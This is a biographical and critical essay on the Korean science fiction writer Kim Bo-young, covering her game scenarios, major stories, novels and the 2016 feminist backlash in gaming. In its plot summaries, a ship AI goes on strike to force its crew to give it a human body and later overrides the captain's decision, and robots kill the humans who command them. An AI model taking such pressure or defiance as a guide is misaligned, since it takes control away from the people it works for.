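# Kim Bo-young: from game scenario writer to leading Korean science fiction author

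## Game work and the first prize, 1999 to 2004

Kim Bo-young (born 1975) is a South Korean writer of science fiction, usually called SF in Korea. She began in computer games, first drawing and then writing for a small studio. In 2004 her first published fiction, the novella "The Experience of Touch", won a national prize, and in 2021 a collection of her stories in English was longlisted for the US National Book Award. SF has become a popular genre in Korea. In *Women are writing the resurgence of sci-fi in Korea* (2025), a Korea JoongAng Daily article, Choi Ji-in, an editor at the genre publisher Rabbithole Books, counts Kim among five writers who "laid the foundation" for its success.

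Around 2000, Kim had little Korean science fiction to build on. She began writing in her teens, when Korea had no SF publishing market, according to the publisher's text in the bookshop Librairie Coréenne's listing for her 2025 book on the craft, *The Thoughts and Writings of Science Fiction Writers*. The publisher has a reason to present her as a pioneer, but critics describe nearly the same situation. Bok (2014), in *Descartes's Descendants*, writes that realism had traditionally dominated Korean literature, that SF lagged in quantity and quality, and that at times hardly anyone outside a small fan base considered it literature. Cho (2014), in *Chronicling Korean Science Fiction*, attributes this mainly to the genre's having relied more on translated foreign books than on original writing, and adds that until the 1990s it produced nothing contentious enough to hold critics' attention. Cho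 also describes a broad and loyal readership, which seems inconsistent with Bok's small fan base unless most of those readers were reading translations.

South Korean science fiction had few outlets, and its magazines opened and closed. Writers fell back on fanzines, the amateur magazines of fan clubs, which Sang Joon Park calls "cradles and lifeboats" in *A Brief History of South Korean SF Magazines*. The genre emerged "in fits and starts" and consolidated later than in Japan or China, according to the *Korea* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. *Crossroads*, a physics institute's webzine that regularly publishes original SF, started only in 2005, a year after Kim's prize. Kwak (2025) writes in *Science fiction's golden age in Korea?* that the literary scene became actively interested in fantasy worlds and the future in the 2000s.

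In *Interview with Kim Bo-Young* (Lim, 2021), Kim said that realism still dominates Korean publishing and that many readers find even the most common science fiction tropes strange. Throughout her career, she has tried to write stories that don't bore her or science fiction readers but that newcomers can still follow, though she says nobody can do both at once.

### Three games at Garam & Baram

Kim got her first job in storytelling at Garam & Baram ("River & Wind"), a team of game developers who had met through bulletin board systems, the dial-up forums of the 1990s. According to Hardcore Gaming 101's *A History of Korean Gaming*, the team was then working in a basement below the offices of its publisher, Kama. Kim joined in this period to help with the graphics. She wanted to be an author, and the team soon moved her to scenario writing, which covers a game's story, dialogue and quests.

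The first game, *Leithian* (March 1999), is an action role-playing game in which the player fights in real time and builds up a group of characters as the story goes on. Its heroine, Ellen, lives in a quiet village until a voice in a dream speaks to her of magic and destiny. Her father then reveals that the tattoo on her neck marks a magical curse, and she has to leave home to find out what it means. According to RPG Gamers, the player steers one member of the party and gives the others general orders. The player improves characters by exchanging experience points for strength or other attributes at special places, rather than by raising their levels as in most such games.

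Kama forced the team to release *Leithian* unfinished, and it shows. In a 2016 review on the game database MobyGames, a player using the name Unicorn Lynx admired its ambition. *Leithian* combined the simplicity of older Japanese action games with the detailed character-building of the American game *Diablo*, and told every party member's backstory in short films of hand-drawn images. The reviewer also found in it a Korean melancholy, unlike the bombast of Japanese games. But players earned experience points so fast that the heroes became invulnerable. Near the end, the reviewer left them standing in a crowd of monsters and they took no damage.

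In April 1999 the team set up its own company with help from one member's parents. It made *Seal* (April 2000), a role-playing game about a world with two rival religions. Followers of the darker religion have raised a god whom a hero sealed away three hundred years earlier. According to NextQuest's *Seal*, a knight named Duran hunts them for personal revenge, joins up with a cheerful young thief named Baldea, and must interpret an old prophecy. The company was already in financial trouble and folded soon after the release. The developers stayed together, worked at two other firms within a year, and in May 2001 joined Grigon Entertainment, where they had fixed hours and a steady salary for the first time.

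At Grigon they made *Narsillion* (early 2002), a prequel to *Leithian* set during a war between two countries, one of which uses magicians as soldiers. Leina came to that country's court as a child and trained there to become one of its best magicians. After yet another mission, she starts to feel guilty and to question why she must obey superiors who order her to kill. The story eventually leads to Ellen's birth, according to RPG Gamers' *Narsillion*. Combat again combines a party of characters with real-time fighting, and RPGFan's *Narsillion Media*, a news item from the time, singled out the balance between the characters' statistics and well-timed button presses. The world of *Seal* outlasted the team, as Grigon reused much of its geography and lore in the multiplayer game *Seal Online*, which has a lighter and more cheerful tone, according to MobyGames' *Seal Online*.

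Kim's role is harder to pin down than the biographies suggest. According to the short note in MobyGames' *BoYoung Kim*, she joined as a 2D artist for *Leithian* and soon took over as story writer for that game and the next two. But none of the credits listed below the note mentions writing. She is credited on *Leithian* with "Sub SD Character", presumably assistant work on the squat, big-headed figures that Korean and Japanese artists call SD, or "super-deformed". She is listed as "Sub Director" for *Seal* and "Main" for *Narsillion*.

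That gap may only reflect how the list is laid out. It shows one line per game, while MobyGames' *Seal* has 74 credits for 33 people, more than two each on average, so the full record could easily include a writing credit for Kim Bo-young. Hardcore Gaming 101 matches the biographical note on her move from art to scenarios, and its account draws on the published recollections of Kim Mukwang, the team's art director. (He gives only one side of the quarrels with Kama; a Kama employee publicly blamed the developers' own business and working habits.) The evidence best supports the version in which Kim Bo-young joined as an artist and wrote the team's scenarios from some point during *Leithian* onward, though it is unclear how much of that game's scenario she wrote.

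Kim told Lim that game writing and fiction are "completely different fields" that call for different talents, and she does not treat her game years as training for fiction. She likens a game script to a docent guiding visitors through a museum. The writer works out how far players must travel and how much time and effort the story will take, then puts signs in the right places so that they do not get lost. A novelist does not have to plan for this, because a reader can only turn the page.

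Rewards are simpler and more direct in a game than in life, and Kim says that where the developer puts them determines whether players fight or cooperate. For example, if a treasure chest's contents go to whoever arrives first, players will race for it and perhaps rob each other. If opening it takes three people, the same players will look for companions. Kim concludes that a developer could in principle build a utopia based on her own philosophy, but adds that chief executives' and investors' desire to make money gets in the way.

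*Leithian* contains the sort of mistake Kim's account predicts, though nothing connects her with it. Players can buy equipment in towns but never find any on their travels, and the 2016 reviewer saw no reason to explore.

Some of the games' subject matter carried over into Kim's fiction, even if the technique did not. According to the MobyGames note, all three games have female protagonists and recurring social and philosophical ideas. Kim has said that "Scripter", a later story set in a game world, draws heavily on her experience as a developer. In *Narsillion*, others have shaped Leina for their own use, and she begins to judge for herself. Something similar happens in the novella that established Kim's reputation.

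### "The Experience of Touch"

In "The Experience of Touch" (촉각의 경험, also translated as "A Tactile Experience"), the narrator receives a clone from a Dr. Yu Shi-hun. The clone has a human body but lives in an incubator and has had no life of its own. The story explores whether the clone and its human original can exchange what they sense, and whether the clone could dream the original's dreams. Everything readers know about the world implies that it couldn't, but according to Bok, whose essay gives the fullest summary in English, the plot advances steadily by overturning that assumption.

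The clone then dies of a virus. Afterwards the doctor tells the narrator that the clone's "dream" was actually its first experience, a rush of colour and harmony that people who live in a constant flood of sensation cannot expect to know. The first thing the clone ever touched was what someone else felt. Until then it had passively taken in human sensations, feelings and thoughts and mechanically imitated them. On Bok's reading, human touch made it a creature that senses and thinks for itself.

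Bok calls this a thought experiment, in which Kim changes one condition of the world and follows the consequences to see which ordinary beliefs survive. The belief at stake comes from René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who set out to doubt whatever he could. He doubted his senses early on, because a dream can feel just like waking life, but he could not doubt that he was doubting, and a mind that thinks must exist (*cogito, ergo sum*). Bok argues that in the novella, touch takes the place that thinking has in Descartes. The clone first touches another person and then comes to think for itself.

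The doctor also reverses Descartes's fear that his experience may be a dream, insisting that the supposed dream was an experience.

The story is an argument against Descartes only up to a point. The *cogito* makes a thinker certain of their own existence, and nobody can run the argument on another's behalf. The clone in the story is dead, and the narrator learns of its inner life from a doctor. A Cartesian could grant that touch woke this mind and still deny that touch proves anything to anyone. The story does challenge the idea that a self is complete before it meets another. Bok's title is consistent with this reading, since it presents Kim as a descendant of Descartes who twists his doctrine.

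Bok also credits the novella with "cognitive estrangement", a term from the critic Darko Suvin, who held that SF must make the familiar world strange in a way the reader can reason about. Bok ranks the novella with some of the great works of the genre for its abundant and careful detail, but warns that it moves only readers who attend closely to bodily sensation.

### The prize and the date of the debut

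The novella won in the first round of the Science & Technology Creative Writing Award in 2004. It was unanimously voted best novella, according to the publisher's biography in Tor Publishing Group's *Kim Bo-Young*. The contest seems to have come more from the science world than from the literary establishment. Donga Science, a science news publisher, ran an item on it that June, and the contest's Korean name refers to creative writing about science and technology without mentioning SF.

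The contest gave an opening to writers who had few magazines to send their work to. The same first round also brought out Park Seonghwan's "Readymade Bodhisattva", about a robot and Buddhist teaching, which later gave its title to an English anthology of Korean SF. Bae Myung-hoon won a later round in 2005 with "Smart D", about an SF novelist who must stop using the letter D after legal trouble with a multinational company. He had already won a university newspaper's literary award in 2004, according to Chung in *Sci-fi, fantasy novels gain strong presence*. Critics have paired Bae and Kim ever since. Bok finds that Bae's thought experiments deal with relations between people, whereas Kim's begin with how people know things and then move to ethics. By 2014 Bae was known in the realist literary world, while Kim's support came from SF readers.

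Sources date Kim's debut to either 2002 or 2004, and 2004 has the better support. Chung, writing in 2010, says she came into the spotlight with the novella in 2002, and MobyGames also gives that year for her debut. KLWAVE's *Kim Bo-Young*, a biography from Korea's state-backed institute for literary translation, puts the debut in 2004, as does Lim. Worlds Without End's *Bo-young Kim* dates the novella to 2002 and the award to 2004, which is the most plausible version. The award did not exist before 2004, so Kim cannot have won it in 2002. She probably wrote the novella in 2002, the year *Narsillion* came out, though an appearance somewhere before the award, perhaps online, would also explain the earlier date.

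Kim was still working as a game developer and screenwriter when she won the prize, according to KLWAVE. She continued to supplement her income by consulting on game stories until 2016.

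## The main books and how they are built

Kim first set out her method in *The Thoughts and Writings of Science Fiction Writers* (SF 작가의 사유와 글쓰기), published in November 2025, some twenty years after her prize. The 232-page book draws on what she learned by writing rather than on literary theory. She wrote it in hindsight and may not have had any of its rules in mind when she began her first robot story in 2000, but the rules fit her earlier books closely and help explain why those books are built as they are.

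### One false premise

When people ask Kim how to create a science fiction world, she often tells them to change just one thing from reality. She later found that some took this to mean the world would hardly change. In a reply quoted by Librairie Coréenne, she says she changes one thing in order to change the whole world, and the other differences follow plausibly from the first. She calls that one thing the "main setting", because a story has only one, just as it has one main character. The main setting has to drive the plot and be central to the conflict, and the ending has to resolve it along with the protagonist's troubles.

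Several of her examples are superhero films. The main setting of the *Avengers* series is "gathering", so the moment when the heroes assemble matters more than the enemy's defeat. *Justice League* has the same main setting, but partway through, Batman decides to revive the dead Superman. If one hero is strong enough to settle everything, nobody needs to gather, and the film loses its drive. In Kim's own story "The Prophet of This World", all living things are fragments of a single being. This premise creates a conflict between unity and division, and the characters come from that conflict. Naban wants to unite with Aman, who wants to divide.

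Kim's second rule is that the main setting must be wrong, openly and without shame, while everything unimportant must be strictly right. She points to Greg Egan's *Quarantine*, which has a reputation as a model of scientifically rigorous SF. The novel depends on the false assumption that the uncertainty found in particles can also occur at the scale of everyday life. The universe in Ted Chiang's "Tower of Babylon" is a cylinder, but the building work on the tower is realistic. The spaceship *Falcon* in *Star Wars* may fly faster than light because the heroes' escapes depend on it. If the ship were only scenery, Kim says, it would have to obey physics, and audiences would be right to complain if it didn't.

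Kim likewise thinks a story should include a robot only if it needs one. She dislikes stories that use robots only to be heartless or mindless, or to suffer discrimination. The world already has plenty of heartless people and people who face discrimination, so she sees no reason to give a robot a part that a human could play. If a self-aware robot appears and the world around it doesn't change, she regards the robot as a metaphor and the story as realist fiction with a poetic image.

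Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", would pass Kim's test. According to Heo Yun (허윤, 2021), in *‘일할 수 없는 몸’을 전유하는 페미니스트 SF의 상상력*, a study of Kim's fiction, the play reached Korean readers in full in 1925, and its artificial workers represent the working class. But they also revolt and destroy humanity, whereas Kim seems to object to robots that represent something but change nothing.

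Because a premise that changes everything is hard for readers to follow, Kim runs two storylines at once. In the film *Interstellar*, for example, viewers who cannot follow the black hole can still follow a father who misses his daughter. Kim wrote "Between Zero and One" out of alarm at competitive education, and it combines time travel and quantum mechanics with schoolchildren cramming for the college entrance exam. A teenager named Soo-ae complains that her teachers are like people from another time. Colin Marshall, reviewing the English translation for the Los Angeles Review of Books, notes that she means this literally, since some of them have come from the Korean War and others from the colonial era.

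Kim had put so much science into this story that she was surprised readers understood it. A university lecturer told her that 90 percent of a class had missed the final twist of "Under the Ground", which contains no difficult science. One class is weak evidence, but it suggests that difficult science isn't the only reason readers fail to follow a story.

### The robot stories

In *Korean SF is Always Korean* (2024), Kim recalls an American magazine asking which works had influenced her as an SF writer. The first that came to mind included two comics, Go Yoo Sung's *Robot King* and Tezuka Osamu's *Astro Boy*. She began her first robot story in 2000, while she was still making games, and finished it in 2005. She wrote a sequel that year and the third part in 2023, when Arzak Livres published all three as *Tales of the Origin of Species*. These dates come from Kim's author's note, as reported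 in *Kim Bo-young spends 23 years completing 'Tales of Origin of Species' trilogy* (Hwang, 2023).

The stories take place on Earth long after humanity has died out. Factories emitted carbon dioxide until the planet overheated and most living things died. The industrial cloud kept thickening until it blocked the sunlight, and the cold killed the rest. Robots took over the factories, then built cities and universities and developed their own philosophy and religion.

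Kim works out what such a world would look like to its inhabitants. Robots do well in the cold and dry, and water and oxygen corrode them, so they class oxygen and soil as harmful and fear even drops of water. They define life as something that has a will of its own, runs on electrical energy, contains a chip and comes from a factory. (Hwang gives a shorter version that doesn't mention a will.) Their biologists study machines, while anything organic belongs to materials science. The definition is a joke but also a reasonable generalisation, because it fits every living thing these robots have met.

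The protagonist, a robot named Kay Histion, at first refuses to believe that organic matter could be alive, then becomes fascinated and helps found organic biology. The researchers find that organic life depends on oxygen and water, and they get a plant to sprout. To go further, they must work in air that rusts their bodies until they can barely move. They endure this with growing rapture, and after Kay has left the laboratory, they make human beings.

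In the sequel, Kay returns thirty years after leaving and finds the researchers worshipping the humans and sacrificing themselves for them. Kay is drawn to the humans too. Their bodies have no motor noise or visible seams, and every robot looks like a flawed copy beside them. Kay decides that these new gods will be the end of robots and kills them, over the protests of Cecil, the one colleague who had understood Kay. Heo reads this as a creation story without the holiness, since the god comes out of a laboratory.

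Some of these robots come close to merely standing in for people. Robot society claims to have abolished "modelism", its version of racism, yet robots of the 2000 series very rarely get a higher education. Other robots take their expressive faces as a sign that they are too emotional for research or administration. Kay belongs to the 1029 series, whose soft facial skin cracks in the open air, and many 1029s pay cosmetic surgeons for gold plating that makes them look like the 700s. Marshall reads this as satire on human society, and on South Korea in particular. Heo also treats the robots as an allegory of humans when interpreting the killing.

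By Kim's own standard, modelism alone would be a poor reason to write about robots, because a human minority could play the same part. But the main plot needs robots, since human characters could not find breathable air poisonous or feel compelled to obey a species that their own laboratory had just made. Kim's standard therefore allows the satire as an addition to that plot.

### The third part and Lee So-yeon's reading

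By the third part, the robots' government treats the human-worshippers as a menace and has almost wiped out the humans. Organic life, including slime moulds and lichens, is spreading anyway. Sia, a surviving human, visits Kay, who now heads the environment agency, and proposes that humans and robots share the planet. Kay refuses, saying that the existence of humans threatens the robots' selves as long as humans can give orders that robots cannot resist.

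Refusing a human goes against Kay's wiring, and the strain overloads the circuits, permanently burning out the part that made Kay hold humans sacred. Afterwards Kay sees the humans as ordinary creatures trying to stay alive, and the hatred disappears along with the reverence. When agency staff arrive to kill the humans, the humans give one last, irreversible order that robots need never obey a human again. Kay is won over because they have given up their best weapon.

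Kim prepares for this bargain with a theory from one of the robots' organic biologists about why so many plants cannot survive without help. The biologist suggests that they made a pact with the animals that ate them. The plants turned most of their bodies into food, and in return the animals looked after them and spread their seed. The novel calls this a symbiosis no different from struggle. Apart from the idea of a deliberate pact, the theory describes farm crops fairly well.

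The fullest scholarly reading of the finished book is by Lee So-yeon (이소연, 2024), in *노출된 몸과 소멸하는 자아* ("Exposed Bodies and Dissolving Egos"). Lee compares Kay to Oedipus, who defies the oracle and finally puts out his own eyes, and sees in both the modern ideal of a self that nothing may violate. Lee argues that this ideal led people to exploit nature and so caused the present environmental crisis. Kay can live alongside humans only after losing part of that self. Lee connects this loss with the philosopher Stacy Alaimo's idea of "exposure", which means opening oneself to potential harm instead of shutting it out. Lee says this experience brings pleasure as well as harm.

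The novel gives this reading some direct support, because the narrator says that what burned out in Kay was something one might call identity or self. But the same circuit made Kay revere humans, and losing it leaves Kay freer. The humans' last order frees every other robot too. Since neither species can command the other any longer, they look more like separate selves on equal terms than like dissolved ones. The pleasure is even harder to find. The robots who adore humans certainly feel it, but Kay changes through extreme pain.

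The novel never explains why robots obey humans. Lee supposes that their makers built in Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require robots to obey humans and forbid harming them. The robots' obedience fits this explanation well enough, but Kay killed humans in the second part, so a determined robot must be able to break any ban on harming them.

(Lee also credits the Korean book with a place on the longlist for the US National Book Award in 2021. That honour went to the English collection *On the Origin of Species and Other Stories*, which contains only the first two parts.)

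Kim wrote a massacre in 2005 as her answer to whether robots and humans could live together, and a treaty in 2023. In her author's note, she explains the change by saying that the three stories could without exaggeration be called the work of three different people, and she hopes readers will see in them someone growing older and changing her outlook.

### The collections of 2010

Happy Reading Books published two of Kim's collections at the same time in 2010, *The Story That Goes Far* (멀리 가는 이야기) and *An Evolutionary Myth* (진화신화). *The Story That Goes Far* includes the first two robot stories and "The Experience of Touch". In many stories across the two books, Kim puts something readers consider normal into a world where it isn't.

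In "The Fifth Sense", which Heo dates to 2002, everyone communicates in sign language. A young woman named Yeon-ju loses her sister in a road accident, and the police suspect the sister of belonging to a cult because she moved her mouth before she died. Readers realise only about halfway through that almost nobody in this society can hear. The few who can hear know when rain is coming or the police are at the door, so others think they can see the future and fear them. Kim is strict about the details. For example, people cannot talk while carrying things, but nobody calls this a disability because everyone has the same limitation. Yeon-ju eventually joins the hearing people and discovers that she enjoys singing.

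Heo argues from such stories that disability depends less on what a body can do than on what a society expects of it. "Superior Genes" (2006) also supports this argument. Ten thousand people live in the Sky Dome, where genetic screening gives them beauty and an average lifespan of two hundred years. Outside, in Kiba, sixty million people live in apparent poverty and pay tax to the dome in produce. Jihun, an idealist from the dome, persuades his fellow citizens to let one person from Kiba use the screening device each year, but hardly anyone accepts the offer. A village chief then explains that the dome's people need constant warmth, vaccinations and huge meals, and would not last a day without the sixty million who look after them.

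The narrator of "Stars Shine in Earth's Sky" (2009) has an illness that makes her sleep for five or six hours every day, in a world where most people never sleep. She refuses treatment because a cure would turn her into someone else. Marshall at first found this allegory unusually blunt for Kim, but changed his mind when the narrator began to speculate about a distant planet called Earth. Her own sky is always bright. If Earth turns as she thinks, its light must come and go, and activity and rest would alternate daily. This gives her illness a physical explanation, which makes the story more than a plea for tolerance.

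"People Journeying to the Future", a series of linked stories in *The Story That Goes Far*, is the largest-scale work in the two books. KLWAVE's profile of Kim calls the series' sweep across space and time unprecedented in Korean SF, and says that she draws on fable and a Buddhist view of the world. It also calls the construction "flawless", perhaps because KLWAVE exists to promote Korean writing abroad.

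The title story of *An Evolutionary Myth* is the clearest example of Kim deliberately getting one thing wrong. Evolution changes populations over many generations, but here it changes one man. A prince flees into the wilderness after his uncle seizes the throne. During a hard winter, his skeleton and organs rearrange, and he sheds his skin and eats it for nourishment. He grows scales and a long tail. He weeps a little for his lost humanity, then reflects that his body is wiser than his reason because it puts survival before dignity. Ordinary people begin to revere him, though he never meant them to.

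Sources disagree about when this takes place. Chung sets it in Goguryeo, an ancient kingdom that lasted from 37 BC to AD 668, and names the prince as Makgeun, son of King Taejo. Kim took the material from the *Samguk sagi*, a history of Korea's early kingdoms. Marshall describes a fifteenth-century crown prince fleeing a cousin. Chung's version is much better supported, since it names both the people and the chronicle, and Heo agrees that the usurper is an uncle. Marshall may have confused this king with the more famous Taejo who founded the Joseon dynasty in 1392. Chung also says the prince becomes a goblin, while Marshall says he becomes a kind of dragon, which better fits his scales and tail.

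"Scripter" (2008), in the same collection, takes place inside a game and is about whether a character is a person or a program. Lim compares the story to a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is human. The problem comes up naturally in a game, because players and scripted characters meet in the same places and look alike. Bok finds a more disturbing question in the story, whether the "I" that senses and thinks could itself be a brilliant programmer's prank. A character who takes that question seriously can't be sure, as the judge in a Turing test can, that he is human himself.

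When *An Evolutionary Myth* was new, Chung wrote that its stories extended the range of Korean SF and fantasy. Chung also placed Kim among young writers who had the insight into human nature that Koreans had expected only from "pure literature".

### *The Seven Executioners*

Kim's first novel, the 560-page *The Seven Executioners* (7인의 집행관, 2013), develops the question that Bok finds in "Scripter". Heuk-young, a prince of the kingdom of Budo, has murdered his brother, the king. The executioners sentence him to death six times, in six worlds set in the past, present or future. Each time he loses his memories and identity, and the executioners program new ones into him. He has to live as whoever they have made him while desperately trying to create an existence of his own.

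In the novel, parallel universes exist and one being can live a different life in each, so Kim builds the book as a series of these lives. This structure also lets her move between genres, which Bok lists as science fiction, detective stories, Chinese martial arts fiction and eschatology (writing about the end of the world).

Bok interprets the plot through Descartes, who imagined an evil demon powerful enough to deceive him about everything. On this reading, the first six executioners are such demons and the seventh is Heuk-young himself, who stands up to them. Descartes answered the demon with the *cogito*, then relied on God to guarantee that the world was broadly as it seemed. Heuk-young has no God to rely on, and the *cogito* doesn't help him much because it proves only that he exists. He needs to know who he is, and he can't rely on his memories for that because his judges have written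 them.

The film director Bong Joon-ho called Kim's fiction "breath-taking" and wrote that it recalled *The Matrix*, *Inception* and *Dark City* before leading into an entirely original structure. KLWAVE says he was praising *The Seven Executioners*, while Librairie Coréenne links the praise to *I'm Waiting for You and Other Stories*, a later collection in English. The praise fits the novel better, because the mysterious beings in *Dark City* rewrite people's memories while they sleep, which is very nearly what the executioners do. Kim had advised on an early draft of Bong's film *Snowpiercer*, so he was not a disinterested reader.

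Bok admires the novel too but calls it complex, and in the same essay contrasts Kim's thorough, meticulous manner with Bae Myung-hoon's clear and nimble style. Kim's 2025 book on writing has a chapter about allowing for readers' memory and concentration. Readers of the novel need plenty of both, because its hero keeps forgetting who he is.

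## The 2016 game industry backlash, "How Alike Are We" and recognition in Korea

By 2016 Kim had published two collections and a long novel, but she still lived mainly on games. She told Lim that game scenario writing, not fiction, was her main source of income when a quarrel over a T-shirt forced her to stop everything she was working on. (Elsewhere in the interview she says the game work "supplemented" her income, which suggests a smaller share.)

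### The T-shirt and the complaints

In July 2016 Kim Jayeon, the voice of a character in the online game *Closers*, tweeted a photograph of herself in a T-shirt with the slogan "Girls do not need a prince". Megalia, a combative feminist group, was selling the shirt to pay for lawsuits by women against men they accused of mistreating them. According to Evans's BBC report *South Korea gaming*, players flooded the game's company, Nexon, with complaints. Nexon quickly dropped the actress, paying her in full but not using her voice. About a hundred women protested, the crowd grew to three hundred, and some men held a counter-demonstration.

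Players then targeted other people's work. Kim recalls that they demanded the removal of anything by a "feminist", a word they applied to anyone who said that being a feminist was no reason to remove someone's work. In her account, illustrators suffered most. Many were women working part-time as subcontractors, without the protection of labour law. Companies took down their pictures to calm the players, but each removal encouraged more complaints. This fits Kim's theory that players do whatever a game's rewards encourage.

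Other reports support much of her account. In 2018 Kotaku reported that a Korean game developers' guild had counted ten women, mostly illustrators, and ten men who had been attacked for supposed links to Megalia. The complaints continued long after the T-shirt incident. Bu's *Support Feminism and Get Expelled from the Game Industry* describes a studio that announced in 2019 that it would drop a freelance illustrator over past statements in support of Kim Jayeon. An industry insider told Bu that companies give in because players' reactions affect sales. In July 2020 the National Human Rights Commission urged companies to resist such demands and help those driven out return to work.

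Kim's game consulting ended that year, though she doesn't say whether players attacked her by name or whether her clients cancelled the work.

### An AI that cannot see gender

Kim had already begun "How Alike Are We" (얼마나 닮았는가, 2017) when the backlash started. Science fiction has many humans in mechanical bodies, and she planned to reverse this by putting an artificial intelligence (AI) in a human body. But she couldn't work out why an AI would want to become human, and she put the story aside for a long time.

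The answer came from her brother, who has a mild developmental disability and could not tell whether a masked singer on television was a man or a woman. Kim realised that other people can tell instantly because they rely on many stereotypes, for example that short people are women and deep-voiced people are men. An AI has no gender and doesn't reproduce sexually, so it would have no reason to sort people this way. The story then developed quickly, and she decided to give it to a publisher who wanted something for an anthology about the solar system.

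The backlash came just as the story was due, and Kim now found her draft too superficial and told the publisher she couldn't let it appear as it was. Because time was short, she sent the revised version to her editor a chapter at a time, like a daily serial. The new version drew on her bafflement at how suddenly hatred can spread in a closed environment. "My stories always contain my present," she told Lim. Something similar happened with *A Plagued Sea* (2020), her story about an epidemic, when COVID-19 broke out while she was writing it.

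"How Alike Are We" is set aboard the *Hyeja*, a supply ship on its way to Jupiter's moon Europa. The ship receives a distress call from Saturn's moon Titan and changes course to bring supplies. The crew begin to quarrel, and the ship's crisis-management AI, HUN-1029, goes on strike. (1029 is also the series number of Kay, the hero of Kim's earlier robot stories.) Hun demands to be transferred into an artificial human body stored on board and treated as the crew's equal. It loses much of its memory in the transfer and narrates the story from inside the body.

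In *한국 SF와 페미니즘의 동시대적 조우* (강은교·김은주, 2020), a study of feminism in Korean SF, Kang Eun-gyo and Kim Eun-ju describe the story as a kind of detective fiction. Hun never wanted to be human. It was following its manual and expected the crew to unite against the stranger among them, which gives Kim Bo-young the motive she had been missing. Some of the men do beat Hun, lock it up and try to rape it, but they also defy the captain, Lee Jin-seo, who eventually sides with Hun. Hun reasons that its methods failed because there is something it can't see, and it studies the crew to find out what.

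Shortly before the men mutiny, Hun asks whether the captain did something wrong before the voyage. Lee replies that plenty of men won't listen to a woman. A South Korean official had deleted everything about sexism from Hun's data, believing that sexism didn't exist. Hun had therefore chosen a crew who shared a nationality and language without considering the balance of men and women. Of the five main crew members, only the captain and the programmer are women. Kang and Kim Eun-ju think many readers will have assumed both were men until this point. Korean makes the surprise easier because a writer can leave a character's gender unstated.

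Kim's own rule is that a story should include a robot only if it needs one, and the twist also gives this story a reason to have an AI narrator. A human living on a small ship would almost certainly notice that the captain was a woman. Kim's original idea had a gap, because an AI with no gender could still learn about sexism from human records. The official's deletion closes that gap and also gives the story a political target. Kang and Kim Eun-ju compare the official to South Korea's interior ministry, which in 2016 tried to raise the birth rate by publishing a map showing the number of women of childbearing age.

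The title refers to how people decide who has a self. According to Hun, they judge by how much the other resembles them, which is only a habit. Hun points out that people have often treated slaves, colonised peoples and other races as less than human. Kang and Kim Eun-ju argue that the men also treat the captain and the AI badly because neither is like them. The captain makes a gentler version of the mistake by protecting Hun because she sees herself in it, and the story hints that its body is female. Later she realises that she too valued Hun for its likeness to her, and apologises.

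### Logical, not ethical

Lim asked Kim why her AI characters follow strict logic and yet end up on the side of good. Kim said she thinks of them as logical in a way that humans aren't, rather than as ethical, though to humans this sometimes looks like ethics. She imagines them as minds that never judge people, whereas most humans judge even when they say they don't.

At the end of "How Alike Are We", even the captain has given up on supplying Titan because the descent is dangerous and unlikely to succeed. Hun insists on continuing as long as someone might be there. It leaves its human body in the captain's arms and goes down with the supplies, using the landing craft as their container. Heo concludes that Hun has become the most human character in the story.

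Kim's explanation requires less of Hun. Hun's job is to deliver supplies, and it doesn't need to return because its data is backed up, so the trip makes sense. But Hun's apparent goodness depends on its task as well as its logic. An AI with orders to protect the ship above all else could reason just as well and leave the people on Titan to die.

Kim's description suits Hun better than it suits her earlier robots, who are not simply logical. Kay kills humans out of fear for the robots' future, and Kay's colleagues sacrifice themselves in worship.

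### Heo Yun on work and disability

Heo's 2021 study, which is mainly about labour, connects "How Alike Are We" with Kim's earlier stories about disability. Heo argues that modern states made work a basis of citizenship, and that disability came to mean being unable to work. An early nineteenth-century American pension law for veterans of the Revolutionary War defined disability by whether a man could do economically productive work, so losing his sight or a leg was not enough by itself to qualify.

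Heo says that gender acts as a disability on the *Hyeja*. Hun had reported that the captain was oversensitive, wary and distrustful of the crew, and treated these traits as signs that she was unfit to command. Her behaviour was in fact a precaution against men who threatened her. She was able to do the job, but the men made it impossible for her to do it properly.

This stretches the usual meaning of disability, but Heo cites a real case in which the South Korean army did the same. It classed Byun Hui-su, a staff sergeant, as disabled after her gender transition and discharged her, although she could still do her job.

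Heo also uses Hun to question the idea of a neutral observer. The philosophers Sandra Harding and Donna Haraway argue that people always know the world from some position, and that claims of objectivity have often hidden the viewpoint of powerful men. Hun seems to have no prejudices, yet it misjudges the captain. The story only partly supports their argument, because Hun goes wrong after someone removes relevant facts and understands the crew once it has them, which supports the need for better information as much as it supports Harding's and Haraway's view.

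Kim returned to machines that don't know about gender in *Holier Than Heaven* (천국보다 성스러운, 2019), which she first wrote for an art exhibition. In one of its stories, a man wakes two hundred years after his death, and his descendants honour him as their creator. He asks for women, but nobody knows what a woman is. He bursts into the supreme council and is outraged to find no men there. Nonhuman beings with names such as Cal and CPU conclude that he has brain damage and put him back to sleep. Their society has no sexes and therefore no sexism to overlook, so their ignorance is funny rather than dangerous like that of Hun, who works among people who discriminate.

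### New readers after 2016

Kim thinks the backlash that ended her game work also helped Korean SF. In her account, it made publishers take a serious interest in feminism, and they soon noticed that most feminist utopias and dystopias were SF. Existing Korean SF writers drew new attention, general readers (most of them women) started reading the genre, and many new writers appeared. She calls 2016 a breakout year for the market.

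Publishing seems to have begun to change in 2016, but the large readership came later. Kang and Kim Eun-ju date the appearance of specialist SF publishers to about 2016. The Korea Science Fiction Award, a contest for new writers, began the same year. Its organiser says in *Women are writing the resurgence of sci-fi in Korea* that about 47 percent of the 44 authors who have debuted through it are women. But the critic Shim Wan-seon dates the genre's breakthrough to 2019. Women made up half of SF readers at Kyobo, the country's largest book retailer, in 2010. They have been the majority since 2020 and reached 68.2 percent in the first half of 2025.

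In explaining the SF boom, Kang and Kim Eun-ju give more weight to popular feminism than to a common explanation, the 2016 Go match in which the AI program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. They doubt that the match is enough to explain the boom, because fast internet in the 1990s and a notorious stem-cell fraud in the 2000s also made a deep public impression without causing one. The feminism they describe grew from online campaigns in 2015, protests over the murder of a woman near Gangnam station in 2016 and the #MeToo movement in 2018. *Every Possible Thing Bar One* (Yang, 2024) also links recent Korean SF to the "feminism reboot" of 2015.

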